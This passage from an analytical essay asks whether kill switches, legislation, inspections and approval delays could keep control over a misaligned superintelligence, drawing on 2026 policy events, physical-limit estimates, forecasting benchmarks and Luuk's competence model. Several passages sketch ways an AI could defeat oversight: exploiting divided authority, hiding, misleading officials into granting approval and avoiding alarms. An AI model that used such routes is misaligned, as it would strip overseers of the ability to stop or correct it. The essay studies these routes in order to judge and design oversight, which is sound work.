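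The Senate's attempt failed faster. On 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, as Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. A single objection blocks such a request, and Senator Rand Paul objected. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor, without hearing from the people involved. His reason was respectable, since slow procedure often protects people from bad decisions, but here it delayed the creation of a lever. An AI that wanted to prevent such laws would benefit from a legislature that rarely acts quickly even when nobody is manipulating it.

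The British government rejected a similar power. Members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). On 11 September the Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (quoted in Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (BBC, relayed by Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

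One country can interrupt access to a foreign AI service, as Italy's data protection authority showed in 2023, when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there for about four weeks and changed some of its practices to return. But the servers were abroad and kept running for everyone else. A British power to switch off AI systems would similarly work best against those running in British data centres and do very little against an AI hosted overseas. Because this limit comes from where the servers are, it would apply even to a very weak AI.

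Britain has instead sought more information. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the new clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such powers would help people notice a dangerous AI but would not give them a way to stop it. The bill has been in development for more than five years, and Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported in mid-November that it still faced a major vote later that month.

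The European Union has gone furthest in writing general rules. Its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it for refusing. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act fits agents badly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries at release, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that lawmakers can assign responsibility to distinct human roles. With an agent, one company may build the model, another may build the product and a third may put it to work, and each knows things the others need. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and this division may delay intervention. Legislators have also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

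Gardhouse and colleagues describe a drawback of divided authority. If each body holds only part of the information or the power, the system keeps running until they combine what they have. An AI that understood these divisions better than the officials did could exploit them just by letting each office assume that another was in charge.

### Why MIRI wants an off switch anyway

MIRI holds that attempts to restrain a superintelligence are likely to fail, yet it has campaigned for an off switch. The two positions are compatible because the switch is meant to stop AI development rather than restrain a superintelligence. In a September briefing, MIRI (2024) defines the switch as the systems and infrastructure governments would need to enact a ban. Governments would identify the companies involved, track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and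 settle in advance who gives the order to stop and who carries it out.

Such a switch is meant for use before a superintelligence exists. The capability gap is small or negative then, and the parties the switch must restrain are companies, researchers and governments, which institutions have restrained before. It counters the attainability premise of the argument from superiority by capping the gap, so even people who think every lever fails at some gap can fully support it, as can people who think the argument is mistaken. MIRI says the switch could also help with more limited accidents, and hopes this will win it wider support than a full ban would get.

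It would still be an institutional lever, with the same weaknesses as the others. Many countries would have to take part, since MIRI thinks that action by the United States and a few close allies would not be enough, and the British refusal shows how readily a government can justify inaction by citing what other countries might do. It would also have to stop some of the most profitable work in the world because of a harm that had not yet happened. It wouldn't have to outwit a superintelligence, but the officials in charge would probably be taking advice from the most capable AI systems available at the time.

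## Whether intelligence has a ceiling low enough to matter

MIRI's off switch would cap the capability gap by agreement between governments, but a natural ceiling on intelligence could cap it without any agreement. If that ceiling were low enough, the attainability premise would be false, because the gap could not grow large enough to defeat the means of oversight in question.

A ceiling on intelligence protects a lever only if it lies below the level at which the lever fails. In the chess example, the reinforced lever had a 50% chance of working with a cap at 400 rating points, but only a 1% chance with a cap at 1,200. The argument from superiority therefore requires only a gap large enough to defeat the most robust lever people have, even if that gap is bounded.

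Paul Christiano, who led the invention of a standard method for training language models from human feedback, was asked in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* whether intelligence has an upper bound. He compared this to asking whether strength has one, and said the answer depends on what one means. For a fixed amount of computation there is a smartest possible program, because there are only finitely many ways to arrange, say, 10⁴⁰ operations. With unlimited computation there is probably no bound. But for a fixed goal, some behaviour is optimal. He thinks no physical system could reach that optimum, because finding it would almost certainly mean simulating every universe the system might be in. So Christiano accepts a ceiling in principle, but it is much too high to help any overseer.

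Yudkowsky and Soares start from the brain and ask how much room there is above it. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another of their book's online answers, they compare transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if imitating one firing took a thousand transistor operations in a row, the machine would think 10,000 times faster than a person:

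10⁹ / (10² × 10³) = 10⁴

They present this as an illustration of what physics allows, not a prediction. Such a mind would also never need sleep, and could copy itself and pool what the copies learned.

This is good evidence that the brain is nowhere near the limit for speed, but weaker evidence about ability, because extra speed helps much more in some tasks than in others. Someone who thinks 10,000 times faster at noughts and crosses can still only draw against a careful child, and fast thinking helps less when a plan has to wait for slow experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a strong advantage in one or two respects may be decisive. That depends on whether those respects determine whether a lever works.

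### Physical limits

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much further AI can improve before it reaches physical limits. They set aside all human constraints, such as regulation. They measure progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were more hardware. If a program can learn as much as before from a tenth of the computation, effective compute has risen tenfold, or by one order of magnitude.

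Their largest estimate is for software. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. In early 2025 they guessed that GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would need 10²⁹ operations to train, or 100,000 times as many. If an operation is worth about the same in both, software could improve by 5 orders of magnitude by learning as efficiently as a person does. It could also become more efficient than the brain, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and the brain evolved through blind search. Davidson puts these further gains at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

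For chip technology, they use Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. Assuming about ten erasures per operation, one joule could power about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with about 10¹³ today. Efficiency could therefore improve by roughly 6 orders of magnitude, but they expect only 2 of those from the current kind of chip. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle be even more efficient.

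The third estimate concerns how many chips the world could make and run. In early 2025, AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. Davidson and colleagues think that share could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would be a 300,000-fold increase, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another 9.

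Software alone could therefore multiply effective compute by about 10¹³, and all three together by about 10²⁴ without leaving Earth. The chip estimate rests on solid physics, but the software estimate is much less certain. It ranges from 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, so the high end is a hundred million times the low end. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough research note and add that progress could slow long before it reached any of these limits.

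How much extra compute improves ability also depends on the task. Suppose a puzzle consists of yes-or-no choices and can only be solved by trying every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a machine that could handle 60 choices could handle only about 140 with 10²⁴ times as much compute. In another task, the same increase might take a machine from beginner to champion level.

The ability gained from each increase can matter more than the number of increases that are physically possible. The table shows the reinforced lever's chance of working when AI reaches the physical limits, for three invented rates of ability gained per increase. In each case, the gap starts at zero and the overseers' tools don't improve.

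| Rating points gained per tenfold increase | Software alone (13 increases) | All three sources on Earth (24 increases) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 72% |
| 50 | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.001% |

If ability rose by 10 points per increase, physical limits alone would preserve the means of oversight, but at 100 points those limits would be too high to matter. Nobody has measured this rate for the abilities that matter most to oversight, apart from some early results on persuasion. Physical limits therefore leave open whether an AI can become capable enough to defeat oversight, but the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that physics will stop intelligence near the human level.

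### Computational limits

Undecidability proofs show that no machine can decide for every program whether it will ever finish, but this mathematical limit constrains an AI about as little as it constrains overseers. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, an online essay about AI that improves itself, explains that such an AI only has to analyse the particular programs it cares about, and can try something else when it can't get an answer in reasonable time.

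Limits on speed are more relevant. Many problems are solvable in principle but take too long, and computer scientists describe their difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. For example, 3SUM is the problem of determining whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, such as the junctions on a road map. The textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points.

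For decades nobody managed to lower either exponent. Researchers assumed that 2 and 3 were the true limits, and used these assumptions to argue that many other problems must be hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved both assumptions in October by showing that *n*^1.9992 steps are enough for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for shortest paths. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended it.

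The saving is tiny. If one ignores constant factors, the new exponent reduces the work on a list of a billion numbers by less than 2%. Halving the work would take a list long enough that

*n*^0.0008 = 2

which means about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The exponents may well fall further. Multiplying two large grids of numbers once seemed to need *n*³ steps, and the exponent is now below 2.372. By mid-November Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had found a different and much simpler fast method for 3SUM. On the other hand, Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not speed up two other famous hard problems with their algorithm. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) also shows that many of the limits derived from 3SUM still follow from a different assumption, with almost the same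 proofs.

Later in October, a more important assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Under the hypothesis, the work needed to solve 3-SAT must grow by at least some fixed percentage, on average, with each added variable. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another the next day, also discovered by a Claude model.

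Neither algorithm is of any practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm but estimated that even the improved version would beat the best existing ones only on problems with more than 2^8,600,000,000 variables. He also proved, within a simplified cost model, that no algorithm of the same general design can gain anything on problems with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. For comparison, the observable universe has fewer than 2^300 atoms. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, a weaker hypothesis from 1990 is still plausible and can support similar conclusions about which problems are hard.

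These cases show why a presumed limit shouldn't be treated as a proven one. All three assumptions rested largely on decades of failed attempts, and AI succeeded where people had failed. But an overseer mostly needs a limit that holds in practice, which it can do even after it has been disproved in theory. For example, if there is no shortcut to opening a lock with a 256-bit key, an attacker has to search about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. An AI with 10²⁴ times the 10²⁹ operations that Davidson and colleagues guessed for GPT-6 could try at most 10⁵³ of them, so its chance of finding the key would be about one in 10²⁴.

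This ceiling is low enough to matter because it lies far below what the AI would need. But the absence of a shortcut is usually an assumption, like the ones that proved false in October, and someone might yet find a shortcut large enough to use. The ceiling also applies only to guessing the key, and an AI could attack something else instead, as with the one-time pad.

### Limits on prediction

To defeat a lever, a misaligned AI has to plan, and planning requires some ability to predict. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even a superintelligence could not make some predictions much better than people can. They distinguish tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, from tasks so hard that nobody can do them well. Their main examples of hard tasks involve predicting chaotic systems, in which a small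 uncertainty grows exponentially. Weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate.

The AI Impacts project works through a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and the player wants to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and neighbouring disks are at least *L* = 5 cm apart. The example compares two balls whose starting positions differ by a tiny distance *d*.

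1. Because the disk is curved, the two balls hit it at slightly different angles. The difference is at least *d*/*R*.
2. A bounce doubles that difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. They travel at least a distance *L* to the next disk, by which time they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart.

With these measurements, 2*L*/*R* = 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes after 12 bounces

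10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² ≈ 0.024 metres

or 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. At that point nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out a way round this, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

Better instruments improve prediction only slightly. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds only about nine more. The ceiling is therefore low, and it applies to any intelligence, because a better understanding of how the ball moves would not raise it.

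Good pinball players nevertheless beat bad ones by a wide margin. AI Impacts explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to them, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. An AI could likewise choose plans that don't depend on predicting anything unpredictable, then watch what happens and correct its course. It wouldn't need long-range forecasts, because each correction would only have to last until the next one.

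A plan doesn't have to predict everything. People build dams and run space programmes despite chaos, so chaos doesn't rule out long-range planning. To argue that chaos protects a means of oversight, someone would have to show that every good way of defeating it depends on predicting something chaotic. Nobody has shown this, and it seems unlikely to be true of oversight that relies on an official's decision or a monitoring program.

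Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos could affect oversight, because individual neurons can behave chaotically. If this makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, an AI would find it harder to manipulate people precisely and for a long time. This might protect a person from complete control, but it would protect them much less against ordinary persuasion. Confidence tricksters succeed without knowing what their victims will say next, because a persuader can watch how someone reacts and try another argument.

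### AI forecasters against the best people

Chaos theory can't give us a specific limit on prediction, like 12 bounces, for politics or economics. The best available evidence on where that limit lies is how AI compares with skilled human forecasters. If the limit is only slightly above what the best people can do, AI scores should rise to about their level and then flatten.

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI models had probably caught up with them on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. The institute's earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, had given the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. The Brier score is the average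 squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The earlier report had projected parity for late 2026, which turned out to be slightly too late.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The objection is fair, but a live contest gave almost the same result. The forecasting platform Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. In the individual rankings, humans took the top four places and six of the top ten.

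de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks the AI systems are not close to their ceiling. A skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, he points out that they still can't read some web pages, which should be easy to fix. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, provides a reason for caution. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, human and AI, and none had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the questions. The price may already contain nearly everything anyone could know, which would suggest a low ceiling. But the same result would appear if markets are merely hard to beat for the forecasters of 2026.

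A low ceiling would be hard to recognise from the scores, because even a perfect forecaster gets some questions wrong. If an event really has an 80% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 80%, and its expected Brier score is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.081 comes from irreducible chance of this kind. AI has only just matched the best people, so the results so far are consistent with it either levelling off or overtaking them soon.

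Even if forecasting accuracy levels off, the consequences for oversight would be limited. The forecaster de Neufville says an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so a system no more accurate than he is could still assess hundreds of plans while he assessed one. A misaligned AI could also influence the events it forecasts, whereas tournament forecasters only watch them. A low ceiling would matter most for a plan that had to work years later without adjustment, such as hiding now and counting on a future government being too distracted to act.

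### The kind of ceiling that would rescue a lever

A lever without a floor needs a ceiling on intelligence that stops the gap from growing while the lever still has a reasonable chance of working. The reinforced lever has a 90% chance only if the gap stays below about 18 rating points, and even a 10% chance requires a gap of no more than about 780. The known physical limits don't come close to guaranteeing either figure.

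The ceiling also has to limit an ability the AI needs to defeat oversight, which for most levers means hiding, persuading people or finding flaws in software. A limit on predicting pinball or the weather doesn't help a lever that fails because nobody noticed the problem. Since the AI has to defeat only one step, every step needs either a floor of its own or a ceiling on whatever ability threatens it. For example, even if a ceiling on persuasion protected the decision to shut down the AI, an AI that was good enough at hiding could keep people from noticing any reason to shut it down.

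People can sometimes arrange matters so that a ceiling falls in a useful place. Suppose that inspectors use a physical source of randomness each week to decide whether to visit a data centre, with a 10% chance of a visit. No AI can work out the schedule in advance, however intelligent it is, because the schedule doesn't exist yet. As long as nobody tampers with the draw, the chance of at least one surprise visit in ten weeks is

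1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

at any capability gap. The inspectors still have to recognise a dangerous system when they arrive, and the randomness doesn't help with that. But if the visit is to check something simple, such as whether a machine that should be off is drawing power, the task is close to noughts and crosses, and greater intelligence gives the AI little advantage unless it can interfere with the check.

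A ceiling far above human ability could also help if the overseers' tools reached it. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one thinks a million times faster. Similarly, an AI looking for flaws in a program could fail, however fast it thinks, if a tool has already found and repaired them all. The capability gap is between the AI and the overseers with their tools, so it would shrink as the tools caught up. But people would have to be able to trust those tools, and at that level they could no longer check most of the tools' work themselves.

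## Whether more intelligence keeps buying more control

Even if the capability gap can grow without limit, a lever could last because each further gain in intelligence gives the AI less additional control than the one before. That would weaken the reach premise, which holds that a large enough gap lets the AI defeat some step of every lever. How much it would weaken the premise depends on whether the AI's total control eventually levels off or keeps growing more slowly.

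In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists do for labour and capital. A marginal return is the extra output from one more unit. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei listed five things that might limit even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, a shortage of data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, constraints from humans such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

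Amodei was mainly asking how quickly AI could do good, so he could assume it would respect the law. A misaligned AI would respect the law only as far as people could enforce it, so one of his five limits is much weaker here. He also considered only the laws of physics absolute and expected most of the limits to loosen with time. For instance, cells grow at a fixed speed, but an intelligent enough researcher might develop a method that no longer requires growing them.

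### Slower gains and gains that stop

Diminishing returns to intelligence protect a lever permanently only if the total power they add stays below what the AI needs to defeat it. Suppose an AI needs 5 units of practical power to defeat a lever, and every doubling of its intelligence adds one unit. Returns diminish, because raising intelligence from 16 to 32 adds no more power than raising it from 1 to 2, but the lever still fails after five doublings. Now suppose the first doubling adds one unit, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on. The total never reaches 2, so the lever never fails, however intelligent the AI becomes.

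A standard formula from economics covers both cases. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an online essay, applies it to AI research, where progress takes both thinking and computing power for experiments:

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *L* is the amount of thinking, *K* is the computing power, and *Y* is the pace of progress, all measured relative to today. ρ (rho) describes how easily thinking can replace computing power. If ρ is negative and *K* stays at 1, no amount of thinking can raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ). As ρ approaches zero, the formula approaches the square root of *K* × *L*, which has diminishing returns but no limit.

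| ρ | Pace with 100 times the thinking | Pace with a million times the thinking | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

With 100 times the thinking, the bottom two rows are so close that noise in a measurement could easily make them impossible to tell apart, although only one of them has a limit. Evidence from small gaps can therefore show that returns are diminishing without showing whether there is a limit. The persuasion experiments described earlier have this problem.

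Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI research at somewhere between 2 and 100 times its present pace. The essay's author thinks the true value is probably between −0.2 and 0. The economists' data mostly come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and the data reflect additional workers, not more intelligent ones. A commenter gives a good counterexample in which the world has today's computers but only one slow researcher, named Bob. The same reasoning would imply that billions of superintelligences could work only about four times as fast as Bob, but existing AI companies already work much faster than that.

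AI research bears on the attainability premise, which concerns how large the gap can grow. But the same formula could also describe an AI resisting human oversight, with *K* as the machines, money and people it can command. If those stay fixed and intelligence is a poor substitute for them, the AI's power has a limit. Nobody has estimated ρ, which measures how easily one can substitute for the other, for that case.

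### Luuk's model of competence

The most detailed recent argument that intelligence buys limited control comes from Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, he divides an AI's competence into three ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1. Intelligence (*I*) is skill at proposing ideas that turn out to be right, given the same knowledge and computing budget. Knowledge (*K*) consists of the established facts the system can use. Control (*C*) is the set of actions it can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access. He combines them as

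competence = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*

The first term represents making discoveries and acting on them, the second represents following known procedures, and the third represents using authority directly, which requires neither intelligence nor knowledge.

Luuk supports this with two historical arguments. Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein, but he couldn't have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and many later observations. Conversely, rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they inherited control of a state.

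The formula is equivalent to *C* × (1 + *K* + *IK*). With complete knowledge, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases competence by half, from 2*C* to 3*C*, whereas doubling control doubles competence. The low value this gives to intelligence follows from Luuk's choice of formula, not from measurement. He chose the formula because it is the simplest with the properties he wanted, and he says it isn't a calibrated law.

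His second argument is more informative, because it explains why intelligence might have limited value. Imagine a system deciding which of many ideas to test next. A share *r* of the ideas are productive. With probability *b*, which represents its intelligence, the system picks the best productive idea. Otherwise it picks at random, and still has a chance *r* of being lucky. Its chance of a productive choice is therefore

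*p* = *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*

On average it needs 1/*p* tests to find a productive idea. Suppose that 5% of ideas are productive, and compare a system with *b* = 0.9 to one with *b* = 0.1. The more intelligent system is faster by a factor of

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.905 / 0.145 ≈ 6.2

There is a limit to this factor. Dividing the top and bottom by 1 − *r* turns it into

(0.9 + *s*) / (0.1 + *s*), where *s* = *r* / (1 − *r*)

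Adding the same positive number to the top and bottom brings the ratio closer to 1, so it can never exceed 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. It approaches 9 when productive ideas are very rare. When every idea is productive, *p* is 1 for both systems and intelligence makes no difference.

The limit is low only because the less intelligent system is already fairly good at choosing. Against a system with *b* = 0.0009, the same calculation allows a speedup of up to 1,000. Luuk's bound is therefore less reassuring the worse the overseers are at choosing, and the argument from superiority is about cases where they are far behind.

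### Slower in the simulations, but not stopped

Luuk tested the bound by simulating a search through 100 ideas in six settings. Systems can test some ideas only after confirming others, and most settings contain many useless ideas. A test takes one unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. In two settings, ten of the most important ideas require approval, so testing them takes 20 times as long in the digital case and five times as long in the physical one. Luuk ran systems at each of five levels of intelligence 100 times in each setting and measured how long each system took to make every gain available to it.

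| Setting | Average time, *b* = 0.1 | Average time, *b* = 0.9 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no useless ideas added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most facts known, many useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The top two rows illustrate what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. Adding useless ideas raised the speedup from 1.8 to 7.5 because the less intelligent system wasted time on them and got slower, while the more intelligent system didn't get any faster. A large advantage from intelligence therefore doesn't imply rapid progress.

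Approval delays reduced the more intelligent system's speed advantage in the digital setting from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that delays disproportionately constrain superintelligent systems. This is true in relative terms, since the more intelligent system took 4.9 times as long as before and the other only 1.6 times. But the delays added about 41 units of time to the more intelligent system's search and 56 to the other's. The ratio fell because similar waits make a bigger difference to a short search than to a long one. Even with delays, the more intelligent system finished well before the other did without them.

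All the systems eventually made roughly the same number of discoveries, and intelligence affected only how long they took. The simulations therefore show how approval can slow an AI, but not how it could stop one. As with slow procedures in institutions, the extra time helps only if people can notice what the AI is doing.

### What the model leaves open about a misaligned AI

In Luuk's model, intelligence can't exceed 1, the level at which a system always makes the best available choice. The system at 0.9 was therefore already close to the limit, and perfect choices made it only 2% to 12% faster. The cap makes sense for a fixed list of ideas, but a more intelligent system might think of an idea that isn't on the list, or find a route that requires fewer discoveries. Luuk assumes that the returns run out rather than showing it, because he defines 1 as the point beyond which more intelligence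 makes no material difference.

He also assumes that a test takes the same time for every system, which he calls the model's strongest commitment. He argues that researchers have to validate a faster method at the old speed before relying on it. This is a good point about the first improvement, but as he acknowledges, later tests can then go faster. If each test made the following ones 10% shorter, 100 tests in a row could take only about as long as ten did at the original speed. Some physical minimum would eventually stop the improvement, though perhaps not before the AI had what it needed.

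Luuk counts it as an increase in control when a system obtains permissions that people didn't give it, and this is the most important assumption for oversight. It reasonably keeps the ingredients separate, but it also means that outwitting a security system adds nothing to the measured value of intelligence. The reach premise is that enough intelligence produces control. A model that treats control as a separate ingredient can show how much an AI could do with a given amount of control, but not how much control it could acquire.

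Luuk discusses the objection that every complex system has a flaw leading to critical authority, and that a superintelligence would find it. He says that if this were true, control-based safety would ultimately be futile and only alignment would help, but he denies that it follows from superintelligence. The AI would have to locate the flaw, obtain the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before people responded, and how hard this is depends on the system. He is right that the objection needs evidence about particular systems, but so does the claim that a particular means of control would hold.

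The simulation also has nobody to deceive, and approval always arrives after the same wait. Real officials can refuse approval, which would make the lever stronger, or an AI can mislead them into granting it sooner, which would make the lever weaker.

Even a correct limit on speed wouldn't limit how much more likely an intelligent AI is to succeed, because mistakes can cost it more than time. Suppose that every unproductive attempt has a 10% chance of alerting the overseers, who then stop the AI. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, fails noticeably with probability 0.1 × (1 − *p*), or fails unnoticed, in which case the AI tries again. Its chance of completing one task before anyone notices is

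*p* / (*p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*))

For the two systems in the earlier example, this is 99% for the more intelligent one and 63% for the other. If a plan requires ten such tasks in a row, their chances of completing it unnoticed are about 90% and about 1%. The more intelligent system is 6.2 times as fast but about 90 times as likely to succeed.

Better alarms help only against an AI that makes mistakes. If the overseers noticed every failed attempt, the more intelligent system's chance of success would fall to 37%. A system with *b* = 1 would never fail, so it would never set off the alarm. Catching errors can guarantee a minimum level of protection only if some errors are unavoidable at any level of intelligence.

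### Fewer and better experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments slow an AI down, but they think people overestimate how much. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, one of their book's online answers, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast. For the same reason, they say, minds that think a thousand times faster than people wouldn't necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster.

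They reply that a better thinker would also spend less time on experiments. It may find the answer in existing data, replace a slow test with a quick one, or run many unreliable tests in parallel. It can combine several questions in one complicated experiment and separate the results afterwards. It can also skip the test by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is correct. People already behave this way when experiments are expensive. Software engineers try things and fix what breaks, while designers of space probes take great care to get everything right before launch.

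Amodei gives the gene-editing method CRISPR as an example of a discovery that more intelligence might have brought about considerably sooner. CRISPR is based on part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but nobody realised for about 25 years that it could edit genes. Much of that delay was apparently a failure to see what was possible.

The Human Genome Project is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They point out that it finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and that better methods did most of the work in the last two years. By these figures, the better methods saved 13% of the time and 10% of the money. The rapid finish shows how much good methods can achieve once they exist, but the preceding decade fits Luuk's view that developing them takes time.

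Both sides also use examples from physics. Yudkowsky and Soares say that careful thinkers could tell general relativity was right before astronomers tested it during the eclipse of 1919, because it already explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Luuk responds to this kind of argument with the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. The examples are compatible, because some theories have strong support in existing data and others don't. An AI doesn't have to convince a scientific community before it acts, but it does need enough confidence to take the risk, since acting on a wrong theory might expose it.

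How much any of this protects a lever depends on what the AI has to learn to defeat it. Inventing a new physical technology would probably take many slow experiments, while persuading an official or finding a flaw in software may take only a conversation or a few seconds of computation. Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest in digital settings, and recommends that critical actions require something physical, such as a person turning a key. His argument therefore supports coarse levers more than levers that consist of software or a single official's judgement.

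Estimates for particular tasks would help settle the disagreement, but few people have made them. Epoch AI, a research group, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that researchers have thought hard about how good AIs might become but very little about how hard specific technologies would be for them to build. It suggests choosing a technology, stating exactly what the AIs can do and what equipment they have, and then estimating how long they would need. It found only one public example, a study of how fast robots could expand solar power. The same procedure would suit levers. Without it, each side can always imagine shortcuts or unavoidable delays that support its view.

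### Chess with missing pieces

Chess lets people measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. A leading engine will predictably beat a person in an ordinary game, but a handicap makes the result less predictable. Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, has versions that start without a knight, a rook or a queen. By December 2025, these versions had played more than a million games online.

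In November 2025, 19 players at a chess club in Jerusalem played slow games against the chess engine Leela, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Most were at rook odds, meaning that Leela started without a rook. Leela won 18 of those 31 games, drew eight and lost five, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, well above ordinary club level, and Leela performed like a player rated 2321. It moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics processor.

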